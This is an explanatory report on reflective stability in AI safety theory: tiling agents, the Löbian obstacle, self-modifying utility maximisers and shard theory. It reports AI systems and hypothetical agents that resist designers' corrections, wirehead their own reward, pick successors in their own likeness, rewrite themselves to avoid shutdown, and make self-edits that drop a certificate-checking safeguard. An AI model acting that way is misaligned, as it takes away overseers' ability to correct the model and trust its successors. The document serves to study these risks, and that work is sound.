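# Reflective stability in shard theory and in tiling-agent theory

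## What it means for an agent to keep its values when it can change itself

In AI safety research, a feature of an agent, such as its goal, is called reflectively stable if the agent, when it can change itself or build its own replacement, will produce only agents that share the feature. This matters for AI because people can copy and rewrite software far more easily than a brain. Designers who are content with a system's values today also need some reason to expect the same values in its later versions, including those the system helped make.

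An agent may edit itself directly, by rewriting its code, stored memory or standing instructions. It may influence its own training, since what it does now affects how the training process changes it next. Or it may build a separate system and pass the work on to it. The word *successor* covers the modified self, the later stage of training and the new agent.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that already make lasting changes to their own parameters, prompts, memories and tools. A few also revise the procedure they use to make these changes. In one such system, Hyperagents, a "meta-agent" can rewrite both the agent that does the tasks and its own improvement routine. Roesner and Kohno ran Hyperagents on a contaminated benchmark in which some tasks used self-signed security certificates, which a careful program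 rejects. The meta-agent added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks from outside the benchmark, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

Reflective stability concerns values that persist because an agent chooses to keep them, and there is less evidence for this than for values that persist by inheritance. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to identify with such things as their weights, their model family or their goal. When such a model could set the mix of self-conceptions in a successor's training data, it raised the share of its own kind to half in 67% to 88% of responses, depending on the self-conception. The scenarios were staged and the self-conceptions were trained in, but the models were still choosing what a successor should be like,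 and they favoured their own likeness.

### Agents, policies and training

An agent, for present purposes, is anything that takes in information and picks actions that push the world towards some outcomes. Decision theory describes agents by what they prefer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry treats preference as comparative: to prefer one option to another is to take it to be more desirable or choice-worthy. A *utility function* turns preferences into numbers, one for each outcome. Since an agent is seldom sure what an action will lead to, it weights each outcome's number by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's *expected utility*:

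EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o), summed over all outcomes o

Here a is the action, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes a, and u(o) is the utility of that outcome. An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility is an expected utility maximiser, or maximiser for short.

A *policy* is the full list of what an agent does in each situation. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines it as a function from observations to actions, counting the agent's memory as part of what it observes, and calls one situation paired with its action a *policy-point*. Self-modification is then an action that overwrites some policy-points. For example, a robot whose policy is to recharge when its battery is low might edit that policy-point so that it keeps working instead.

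Most current AI systems get their behaviour from training, not from a utility function that someone wrote down. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. In *reinforcement learning*, the network acts, a scoring rule gives it reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. A *gradient update* is one such adjustment, a small shift of the parameters in the direction calculated to improve the score most. Training by gradient descent consists of a great many of these updates, and engineers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, along the way. Each checkpoint is a successor of the one before it. The network affects its own training because its behaviour supplies the data. For example, an agent that never enters a certain room collects no reward there,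 so no update strengthens whatever it would have done inside. *Value drift* is a change in an agent's values, caused by training or anything else, that the agent would not have chosen according to the values it already had.

### Consistent and stable

The two central definitions concern a property of an agent, such as a goal or a way of making decisions, and the successors that an agent with that property would approve of.

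- The property is *reflectively consistent* if an agent that has it approves of successors that also have it. The agent may approve of other successors too.
- The property is *reflectively stable* if an agent that has it will build or become only successors that also have it.

The agent approves changes to itself by its present standards, but this is not automatic. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concluded that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and evaluates them by its current utility function. An agent that evaluated the future by whatever utility function it would have by then could score very well by giving itself one that any outcome satisfies.

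A *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough, shows how the two definitions differ. Let utility be 1 if some task succeeds and 0 if it fails, so that a plan's expected utility is its chance of success, and let the agent accept any plan with a chance of at least 90%. Suppose it considers building a successor to do the task. If it builds another satisficer with the same rule, it estimates a 92% chance of success, because the copy will accept a plan only slightly above the threshold. If it builds a maximiser, which will look for the best plan, it estimates a 99% chance.

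Both options meet the satisficer's threshold. The agent approves of building a copy of itself, so satisficing is reflectively consistent, but it also approves of building the maximiser, so satisficing is not reflectively stable. Its rule doesn't rank the maximiser's 99 above the copy's 92, so which successor it builds may depend only on which one it thinks of first. A maximiser given the same choice compares the two figures and builds the maximiser, so a line of satisficers that once produces a maximiser will probably not return to satisficing.

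The satisficer's consistency depends on how reliably it can build a copy of itself. Suppose the copy would accept a plan with exactly a 90% chance of success, and construction fails 3% of the time. The overall chance of success is then 0.97 × 0.90, or about 87%. This is below the satisficer's 90% threshold, so it refuses to build the copy.

Some properties fail both definitions, such as following *causal decision theory*, which judges an action only by what the action causes. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it foresaw that the agent would leave a smaller, visible sum on the table. The causal agent reasons that its choice can no longer affect the contents, takes everything, and finds the box empty. Before the prediction, though, the same agent can see that rewriting itself to leave the small sum would cause the predictor to fill the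 box, so it rewrites itself and is no longer a causal decision theorist. Demski and colleagues regard a decision theory that recommends its own replacement as in some sense inconsistent, and they use this as a test of rationality.

### Stable in what respect

An agent can be stable in one respect and not in another. If the satisficer's task is making paperclips, the maximiser it may build will also make paperclips, so the goal survives but the decision rule does not. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky distinguishes stability of the utility function, of the decision theory, and of the prior, meaning the probabilities an agent starts from before it has seen any evidence.

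Yudkowsky cares about reflective stability because some faults in an AI, such as a wrong goal, do not correct themselves. An AI that misunderstands general relativity has reason to fix the error as it improves, whatever it wants. An AI that wants paperclips when its makers wanted human flourishing has no reason to change its goal, because the goal is not wrong by its own standards. The goal's stability is then bad for the makers. An editorial note on Arbital's *Reflective stability* page warns against reading "reflectively stable" as a compliment, and the paperclip case is one of its examples.

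The fourth question, and the most practical, is whether an agent keeps its safeguards. Demski and colleagues point out that a highly capable system must start with safeguards and also have no motive to remove them later, whether by editing itself or by manipulating people. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a definition for this purpose. Roughly, a goal is corrigible if an agent that has it accepts being corrected, and *recursively corrigible* if it is corrigible and any agents it gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. The definition is deliberately circular, because otherwise an agent could accept shutdown for itself and build a helper that doesn't accept it.

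Demski and colleagues argue that a desirable property will not generally persist in isolation, because any other property that the argument for its persistence relies on must persist too. For example, if an agent keeps a safeguard only because it believes the safeguard uses few resources, that belief must last along with the safeguard.

Authors use these terms loosely. Yudkowsky's page uses "reflectively consistent" for an AI that will, other things equal, choose only designs that share its property. This is the stronger of the two notions above. Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties *tiles* when an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. Such an agent may have no motive to keep them either, and may happen to change them because of its circumstances, as the satisficer does.

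*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* applies "stable" to an agent's whole behaviour. It describes a retiring leader who chooses a successor before anyone knows what situation the successor will face. The leader is stable if, whenever some candidate would produce the same results as the leader in every situation, the leader's choice also leads to those results. The paper proves that, among agents whose choices depend only on the probabilities of outcomes that each action offers, the stable ones are exactly the expected utility maximisers. A satisficer that takes the first acceptable option is therefore not stable. This definition is more demanding than most safety questions need, since a designer may accept nearly any change to a system that preserves its goal and safeguards.

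From here on, this report uses "reflectively consistent" only for the weaker sense and "reflectively stable" only for the stronger, whichever term a source uses. "Tiling" means that a set of properties repeats from agent to successor because each agent does not want to change them.

### Two research programmes

Tiling-agent theory began with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 announcement of their draft paper, they refined the work at two MIRI workshops, one in November 2012 with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano and one in April 2013. They modelled a self-modifying AI as an agent that approves of building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.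 Their agents had to prove that an action was acceptable before taking it, which ran into the Löbian obstacle, a limit on what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. Abram Demski has continued the programme, and *Understanding Trust* replaces proof with expected utility. The method is still to describe an idealised agent, state the assumptions and prove a theorem. Demski and colleagues say such theorems are still far from providing significant practical guidance.

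Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory in September 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes human values as influences on decisions that reward has built up over time and that particular contexts activate. When someone sees a friend smile, for example, the brain's reward system responds and the thoughts that led to the moment grow stronger. This produces a "friendship-shard", which inclines the person to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby. The wiki entry *Shard Theory* describes the larger programme as a study of how the details of training shape the values an agent learns, in artificial networks as well as brains. Turner argued informally, without a theorem, that an agent's strong values will persist once it can think about itself, and that its many shards may reach a "values handshake", a bargain that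 merges them into one consistent set of preferences.

Both programmes raise two questions. The first is what each one guarantees, for which agents and in which respect, and whether the guarantee is of consistency or of stability. The second is whether any of it applies to the networks that companies now train. Such a network has no utility function written down inside it, and it proves nothing about its successor before the next gradient update. Its engineers, rather than the network itself, mostly decide what that update will be.

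## The argument that an agent with one goal will preserve it

The case for expecting an agent to keep its goal usually begins with a thought experiment about Gandhi. He does not want people to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill. He refuses it because he expects that he would then kill people, which is bad by his present values. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* extends the reasoning to a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Suppose it expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal, and 50 if it edits itself to want thumbtacks. It keeps its goal, because it judges both options only by the number of paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*,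 give the same reason, that an agent can judge a new goal only by its old one.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The agent can predict what it, or whatever it builds, would do after the change.
- It judges that future by the goal it has now.
- Its goal concerns the state of the world, whoever brings that state about.
- Changing the goal affects the world only through what the agent then does.
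- The agent takes the best option available.

An agent that meets all these assumptions will refuse any change that would hinder its present goal. It will also build new agents only if they serve that goal at least as well as a copy of itself would. This is close to reflective stability, but each assumption can fail.

### Predicting the effect of a change

On Arbital's account, an agent that pursues outcomes and understands how its own code leads to them will want its preferences to stay the same. Keeping them the same also takes skill. A less capable paperclip maximizer may rewrite its planning code to run faster without noticing that the new version counts paperclips differently. If it can't tell safe edits from harmful ones, it can protect its preferences only by no longer editing its code, so it also gives up the improvements.

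Everitt and colleagues made this dependence on foresight precise. In their model, the agent makes a move in the world at each time step and also chooses the policy it will follow at the next step. In a variant, it chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy. The agent can make any modification at any time. This overstates what real systems can do, but if an agent with this much freedom does itself no harm, one with less freedom should not either.

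The utility function gives each step a number between 0 and 1. The agent adds these numbers up, multiplying the number for k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ). Everitt and colleagues compare three agents that calculate this total differently.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge a later step | Policy it expects to follow later | Result |
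|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either its present or its later policy | Gives itself a goal that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one, whatever it edits | Is indifferent to changing itself |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have by then | Makes only harmless changes |

One example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it enter a command setting its own utility to 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic agent sends the command, since a score of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), and no sequence of chess games can score higher. The ignorant agent still cares about winning, but it assumes that it will keep playing as it does now, so it is indifferent to the command and may send it by accident. The realistic agent refuses to send the command because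 it foresees that its later self would have no reason to look for good moves and would lose games.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal, as judged by the first utility function. Suppose the present policy is optimal and the agent considers a next policy that would respond badly to some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so switching has a lower expected value than keeping the present policy. An agent with an optimal policy never takes the lower-value option, so the next policy must be optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to each policy after that.

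In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard had proved that an agent will not modify its utility function if it changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition, and their agent can break ties in any way without harming itself.

The theorem guarantees the agent's performance but allows its goal to change. A chess agent that always chooses to play White could delete its interest in winning as Black, because the deletion wouldn't affect any game it chooses to play. If its designers later made it play Black, it would no longer try to win. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

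Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well, since such an agent maximises the original utility function by definition. A designer still has to build such an agent. They warn that an agent built to optimise the utility of each moment as it comes, as in reinforcement learning, has an incentive to modify itself.

### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that a rational agent must judge the future by its present goal. They distinguish choosing one's ends for good reasons from taking suitable means to the ends one has, and argue that an agent that drops a goal does not thereby fail to take suitable means.

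Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day without pressing it. On the second day she stops painting, but by then she has no goal that painting would serve. On this view, she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time.

The obvious objection is that Marian failed on the first day, when she left the button alone. Southan and colleagues reply that an agent must normally secure the means it will need later, but need not preserve the goal itself, because by the time the failure occurs the agent no longer has that goal. A critic of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* on the web forum LessWrong answered that irrationality is failing to take the necessary means, whether or not the agent ever experiences the failure. On the first day Marian wants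 a blue wall, and she must keep that goal to get one.

The critic is right about any agent that wants the wall to be blue. The reply works only for an agent that instead wants never to fail at a goal while it has that goal. Southan does not predict that AIs will abandon their goals, and accepts that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely. The definition of rationality does not settle how a given AI cares about things. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that scores each moment by the goal it has at that moment would want to switch immediately to a very easy goal. Everitt's hedonistic agent does this, although Southan denies that the paper's argument depends on agents of this kind.

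### Goals about one's own conduct

Gandhi's refusal also depends on his caring about deaths, whoever causes them. An AI might instead have a rule that it must not lie. If it builds a second AI to deal with customers, the rule gives it no reason to make that AI honest, because the first AI doesn't lie by building one that does.

Edits to the AI itself are less clear. If the rule covers everything the AI will ever say, and the AI regards its later self as itself, the rule counts against an edit that would make the AI lie. If the rule covers only the statement the AI is about to make, it allows the edit.

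People often think of responsibility more broadly. Someone who builds a robot to hurt a friend has been a bad friend, even though the robot did the hurting. A rule that reflects this broader view would cover an agent's successors, but only because it includes what they do. A goal about the state of the world covers successors without that addition.

### Changing a goal in order to serve it

An agent can also serve its present goal better by giving that goal up. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button changes its goal to pressing the right one as often as possible, and pressing the right button changes it back. The AI should press the left button, even though doing so changes its goal.

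Miller and colleagues give a less artificial case, in which other agents respond to what the AI wants. An AI promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, giving the reward would only set back the AI's goal. Alice foresees this, doesn't believe the promise, and treats the AI badly. If the AI could visibly change its utility function to put a large penalty on breaking its word, Alice would trust it, and the AI would do better by its original goal. Concern for its reputation might give the AI enough reason to keep its promise without this change. Miller and colleagues reply that an AI able to edit itself has less to lose by breaking its word, because it can repair its reputation later with another edit.

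They set three conditions for such changes. The agent must expect the change to lead to better results by its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. In their story, a paperclip maximiser fears that its programmers will switch it off, so it rewrites itself to give their wishes equal weight with paperclips. Later it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to. The AI judged the change by the goal it had at the time, as the Gandhi argument requires, and still changed that goal. An AI far stronger than everyone around it would have no reason to bargain in this way.

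Gallow also asks how often an agent would want to keep its desires if they were picked at random from all possible ones, and finds that rational choice is biased towards keeping them. This supports the usual argument as a claim about what agents tend to do, but falls well short of guaranteeing that an agent will preserve its goal.

### Small errors in choosing can grow

Real agents do not always find the best option. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses Everitt's model to study an ε-optimiser. Like the satisficer, this agent accepts options that are good enough, here meaning within a small amount ε of the best one.

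Discounting makes this slack dangerous. Suppose a self-modification made today will cause a loss of size δ, k steps from now. Today's agent counts the loss as only γ^k × δ and tolerates it if that is no more than ε. The loss can therefore be as large as

min( ε / γ^k , 1/(1 − γ) )

by the time it arrives, where the cap 1/(1 − γ) is everything the agent could have gained from then on. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the cap is 10. The possible loss is about 0.03 after 10 steps and 1.9 after 50, and after 66 steps it reaches the cap. An agent with the same ε that could not modify itself would never lose more than 0.01. With γ = 0.99 the collapse takes more than 900 steps.

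Errors in the agent's knowledge do not grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent that always picks the best option but has a utility function that is wrong by up to ε at each step. It can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 with the figures above. This is worse than the ε-optimiser's loss at the start, but it does not grow, because the agent preserves its slightly wrong goal just as a perfect agent would preserve the right one. The same holds for an agent that has slightly wrong beliefs or discounts the future too steeply.

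These are worst cases that assume unlimited self-modification and no human to correct the agent, and Tětek and colleagues do not expect every such agent to do so badly. Whether the result is alarming also depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care less about later steps, the total loss as they see it never exceeds ε. Tětek and colleagues think designers are more likely to add discounting for convenience, because planning for the distant future takes too much computation, in which case the later losses count fully to the designers.

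### Many different goals preserve themselves

When the Gandhi argument works, it works for almost any goal. Yudkowsky calls this a *reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, meaning that an AI could be one way or another, and either version would want to stay as it is. Despite the word "consistent", each version is reflectively stable in the strong sense.

Goals are the standard example of what an agent will preserve, but some decision theories also seem to preserve themselves. Updateless decision theory, which picks the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation, appears to do so. So does "son of CDT", the theory that a causal decision theorist would write into its own replacement. Priors behave similarly. Suppose an AI's prior assigns too much probability to a stranger's promise of an astronomically large reward, which lets the stranger extract money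 from it. The AI will see nothing to fix, and it will build successors that the stranger can also exploit.

Stability is therefore no evidence that a goal is good. In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, Paul Christiano describes two ways to get such features right. Designers can work out the right settings and build them in, or they can build an AI that wants to defer to human judgement, including on priors and decision theories. Christiano prefers the second, because designers will need methods for deferring to people about values anyway.

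Everitt and colleagues show that a realistic agent whose first utility function is mistaken will resist its designers' attempts to change it. An agent whose utility function changes as it learns has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't learn, since it will better achieve its present goal if that goal keeps guiding its actions. Deference to its designers would have to be part of the agent's goal from the start, so that accepting a correction serves that goal.

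### From stability back to expected utility

The arguments so far concern whether a maximiser keeps its goal. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* instead derives maximisation from stability, in a theorem with two axioms.

One axiom, consequentialism, requires the agent's choice to depend only on the scenario, which is an ordered list of options. Each option is a *lottery*, meaning a probability for every possible outcome. The other axiom is reflective stability in the retiring leader's sense. If a candidate would match the leader's results, the leader's choice must lead to those results.

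A simple case shows how the axioms conflict for an agent that is not a maximiser. An office manager always takes the first option on any list. The list will be "tea, coffee" half the time and "coffee, tea" the other half, so a like-minded successor would have an even chance of choosing tea or coffee. A rival candidate would always choose tea. If the like-minded candidate comes first, the manager's list of successors is "even chance, certain tea", and stability requires taking the first item.

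Suppose instead that the list is "tea, coffee" half the time and "tea, tea" the other half. A like-minded successor would always get tea, while a rival who takes the second option would get coffee half the time. If the rival comes first on the manager's list, that list is again "even chance, certain tea", but the manager must now take the second item to be stable. A consequentialist must choose the same way from the same list, so the manager cannot be stable in both situations.

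The general proof uses the same method. If an agent passes up a shift from tea towards coffee in one scenario and the reverse shift in another, someone can construct a pair of situations like the manager's, so a stable consequentialist never does both. The proof treats lotteries as points in space and collects all the directions in which the agent could have moved from its choice but did not. These directions form a convex set, so any blend of two of them is also in the set. The set never contains both a direction and its opposite.

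A standard result in geometry then guarantees a flat boundary through zero with all the rejected directions on one side or on the boundary. The line perpendicular to that boundary gives each outcome a number, and the agent always picks the lottery with the highest expected number, so these numbers are its utilities. Where lotteries tie, repeating the construction within the boundary gives a further set of utilities to break the tie. The converse is easier to prove, because a successor that does as well as possible in every scenario also does as well as possible on average, so a maximiser has no reason to prefer a different one.

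Someone who thinks values depend on context would reject the consequentialism axiom. An agent that chooses tea at home and coffee at work, from identical lists, violates it. The manager's case also relies heavily on the axiom, since the trouble arises because the manager's choice cannot depend on who the candidates are. An agent that considered more than the lotteries and appointed whoever would act as it does could be stable without maximising anything. A defender of the axiom can answer that an agent that cares only about results has no reason to care who produces them, but an agent with contextual values may not care only about results.

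Another way to fit context in is to describe outcomes more finely, so that tea at home and tea at work count as different outcomes with different utilities. The agent is then a maximiser, and its dependence on context persists as part of what it wants. But if outcomes are described finely enough, almost any behaviour counts as maximising some utility function, so the theorem no longer rules out much.

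## Agents that must prove their successors safe

Everitt's realistic agent keeps its goal because it can foresee what its later self will do. This is hard when the successor is the better reasoner. In their 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied an agent that relies on proof instead, and asked what it could prove about a successor without knowing which actions the successor will take.

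### An agent that acts only on proof

The agent has a goal G and reasons in a formal system T, a fixed list of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them. T includes axioms that describe the agent's surroundings, as well as ordinary arithmetic, which is enough to express statements about computer programs and about T's own proofs. The agent may take an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action achieves G.

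Suppose the agent, A₁, is a program that controls a dam, and its goal, G, is that the water never rises over the top. A₁ can set the spillway gate itself or install a new controller, A₂, to set it. Installing A₂ is an action like any other, so A₁ must first prove that G will hold if it installs A₂.

A₂ follows the same rule and uses the same system T. A₁ can read A₂'s code and see that the gate's motor moves only after the program has checked a valid proof. A₁ can therefore prove the following for every gate position b:

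(1) If A₂ sets the gate to b, then T proves "if A₂ sets the gate to b, the water stays down".

What it needs is this:

(2) If A₂ sets the gate to b, the water stays down.

A₁ must also handle the case where A₂ finds no proof and never moves the gate. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require a proof that nothing important happens in that case.

The step from (1) to (2) only removes the words "T proves", but A₁ cannot take it because T does not prove the general principle that whatever T proves is true.

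### Why A₁ cannot check each action

A₁ could avoid the step by predicting which position A₂ will choose and checking it. But if it can do this, it gains little by installing A₂. Under the *Vingean principle*, an agent must therefore be able to trust a successor whose exact actions it cannot predict.

The Alignment Forum page *Vingean reflection* illustrates this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they understood how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it was trying to win and reasoning effectively. In the 2013 model, the principle becomes a rule that A₁ may refer to A₂'s actions only in general terms, as in "for every position b that A₂ might choose".

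This rule makes the problem hard because A₁ has to approve A₂ before A₂ has proved anything. If A₂ sent A₁ a finished proof, A₁ could check it line by line and accept the conclusion. For any particular proof, arithmetic proves that if it is a proof of some statement, then the statement holds. Artemov (2026) calls this principle explicit reflection in *Provability of Consistency*.

Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) shows that a milder version of the problem arises even when nobody builds a successor. Suppose A₁ has a short proof that some statement is provable, but the proof of the statement is astronomically long. A₁ cannot act on the statement, even though it knows a proof exists.

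### Löb's theorem

The obstacle comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. For any consistent system T that includes arithmetic:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

By the theorem, if T can show that its proofs of φ are reliable, then T already proves φ. T therefore cannot show in advance that any proof of φ would be reliable while leaving open whether such a proof exists.

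The derivation is short. Write □φ for "T proves φ". It uses three facts about T:

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- T proves □φ → □□φ.

Arithmetic also allows a sentence to refer to itself, so there is a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ), from the definition of L.
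2. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 1 by the first fact.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 2 by the second fact.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 3 by the second fact.
5. □L → □□L, by the third fact.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ, from line 6 and the assumption.
8. L, because line 7 is equivalent to L.
9. □L, from line 8 by the first fact.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

By Löb's theorem, if T proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. When φ is 0 = 1, Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent system of this kind does not prove its own consistency.

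In the dam example, statement (2) for a shut gate is "if A₂ shuts the gate, the water stays down". A₂ must prove this before it may shut the gate. Both agents use T, so A₂ can find any proof that A₁ can. If A₁ could prove (2) for every position, A₂ could prove it too, and its rule would then permit it to shut the gate in a flood. This is the *Löbian obstacle*, which prevents an agent that reasons in T from approving an equal successor by showing that T's proofs are reliable.

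### Each generation weaker than the last

A stronger system can prove a weaker one reliable. Let T+1 be T with an extra axiom for every φ, "if T proves φ, then φ". Let T+2 be T+1 with the same kind of axioms about T+1. Three controllers can then follow one another:

- A₃ reasons in T. It sets the gate to a position once T proves that doing so keeps the water down.
- A₂ reasons in T+1. It knows from A₃'s code that T will have proved any position A₃ chooses to be safe. The extra axioms let it conclude that the position is safe, so it may install A₃.
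- A₁ reasons in T+2. It can approve A₂ in the same way, because it has axioms about T+1.

When A₃ needs replacing, it cannot approve a copy of itself because it lacks the axioms "if T proves φ, then φ". It can either hand over to a controller with a system weaker than T or keep running the dam itself. Starting A₁ with T+100 would only have made the line of successors longer. Starting with a system that includes T+1, T+2 and every later level does not help either, because such an agent can approve only a successor at some particular finite level, and each successor after that must be weaker than the last.

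Each generation also loses some ability to reason. In the *hydra game*, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new ones in response, but the player always wins eventually. Arithmetic with the extra axioms proves this for all hydras at once, while arithmetic alone proves it only for each given height. If the safety of some gate setting depended on a fact like this, A₂ could use the setting but A₃ could not.

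A designer would want each generation to reason at least as well as the one before, but here their reasoning can only get worse. Using T+2 is not reflectively consistent, since an agent that uses it cannot approve a successor that also uses it.

### Two chains that do not run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which each agent approves the next and no agent's system ever falls below T.

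The first is an endless descending chain of systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Each is T plus axioms stating that whatever the next system proves is true, so no system has axioms about its own reliability. In this simple form, however, the chain is inconsistent. All the systems are built alike, so T₀ can show that raising every index in a proof in T₀ by one gives a proof in T₁. T₀ therefore proves that T₁ proves whatever T₀ proves and, by its axioms, that whatever T₀ proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T₀ then proves every statement.

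The repair attaches a condition to each system's axioms. The axioms of system n apply only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard set theory, which is much stronger than arithmetic. Checking any one number is a finite calculation, so each agent can use its own axioms. But T cannot prove the condition for all numbers at once, because that would prove ZF consistent. T₀ therefore cannot show that raising the indices is always allowed, so the contradiction does not arise.

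However, T₀ can still prove that the old contradiction would follow if the condition held for every number, so it proves that the condition fails for some number. This means T₀ proves that ZF contains a contradiction, which is almost certainly false. Suppose an agent that reasons in T₀ has the goal that a bell will ring one day. It could connect the bell to a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF and rings the bell when it finds one. T₀ proves that the bell will ring, but if ZF is consistent, it never will.

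A goal like the dam's is safer. If the axioms fix the water level at each moment, and the water will rise over the top at some time, T₀ can prove by calculation that it will. If T₀ also proved that the water never rises over the top, T₀ would be inconsistent, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show that it is consistent.

The second construction, *parametric polymorphism*, uses a single system, Tκ, for all the agents. Tκ contains a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number. Its special axioms state that if κ is above zero and Tκ proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. Each agent needs a proof that the water will stay down for the next κ steps, instead of forever.

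Suppose A₂ will set the gate only when it has such a proof. If κ is above zero, A₁ can conclude that the water will stay down for κ − 1 steps after A₂ takes over. Installing A₂ takes one step, so if A₁ can also prove that the water stays down during that step, it has a proof for all κ steps. If κ is zero, there is nothing to prove. A₂ can approve A₃ in the same way and in the same system, and every later agent can do the same for its successor.

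Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here because Tκ does not prove that κ is above zero, so it never proves its own reliability outright. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show that the axioms are true whatever number κ stands for, provided that T is true of the natural numbers. The axioms hold trivially for 0, and if they hold for n they also hold for n + 1. Someone outside the system can therefore set κ to any number, such as a million, and conclude that the water will stay down for that many steps.

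Only an observer outside the system can draw this conclusion. κ refers to nothing in the world, and an agent must assume something about κ to prove that the water will stay down for even one step. It is hard to say what it would mean for an agent to believe such a system, though this seems a less serious problem than proving a false statement about ZF.

### Changing the rule for action

A designer might loosen the rule for action instead of changing T. Suppose the agent may take any *permitted* action, where an action is permitted if it is safe or if T proves that it is permitted. From this definition, T proves "if T proves the action permitted, then it is permitted". By Löb's theorem, T then proves every action permitted, including shutting the gate in a flood.

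The blog post *Working through a small tiling result* gives a more careful rule for a toy problem. Someone asks a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor. The goal is for every program in the line of successors to accept the chocolate. If a program accepts Y only when T proves that every program in any line starting with Y will accept the chocolate, it cannot accept a copy of itself because of the usual Löbian obstacle.

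The post instead defines a program as good if it takes the chocolate and T proves that each successor it accepts is good. A good program must meet both conditions, whereas the failed rule allowed any action that was safe or provably permitted. A program that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves good is good by definition. T proves that this program is good, so the program accepts a copy of itself.

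The program can establish only that a proof will exist for each successor it accepts. To conclude that the whole line will take the chocolate, someone must also assume that T's proofs are correct. The post calls the method brittle because small variations defeat it. For example, the program rejects a candidate that accepts successors based on a proof that they can be proved good.

Weaver's solution weakens what the agent must establish. It adds the word *assertible* to the system, for statements that have a perfect rational justification. The axioms allow the step from φ to "φ is assertible" but not the reverse. The logic also drops the assumption that every statement is either true or not, since that assumption would bring back a contradiction. The resulting system proves that each of its own theorems is assertible. An agent may then act when it is assertible that the action achieves G.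 If the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

This works well when A₂ only proves theorems for A₁ and never acts. Weaver suggests applying it to self-modification by restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. Once A₂ may act for itself, Weaver needs an endless sequence of unspecified numbers, each greater than the next, which resembles the κ device. Weaver thinks the problem as posed probably has no solution without something similarly odd.

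### Changing the logic of belief

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that Löb's theorem holds for any notion, not just proof, that satisfies the three facts listed above in a language that allows self-reference. The notion could be knowledge or belief, in which case the third fact becomes *positive introspection*, the principle that whoever believes something also believes that they believe it. Most standard logics of knowledge and belief include or imply this principle, and they also assume that knowledge is true or that beliefs are consistent. Ahrenbach shows that these logics become contradictory once agents can consider sentences about their own beliefs.

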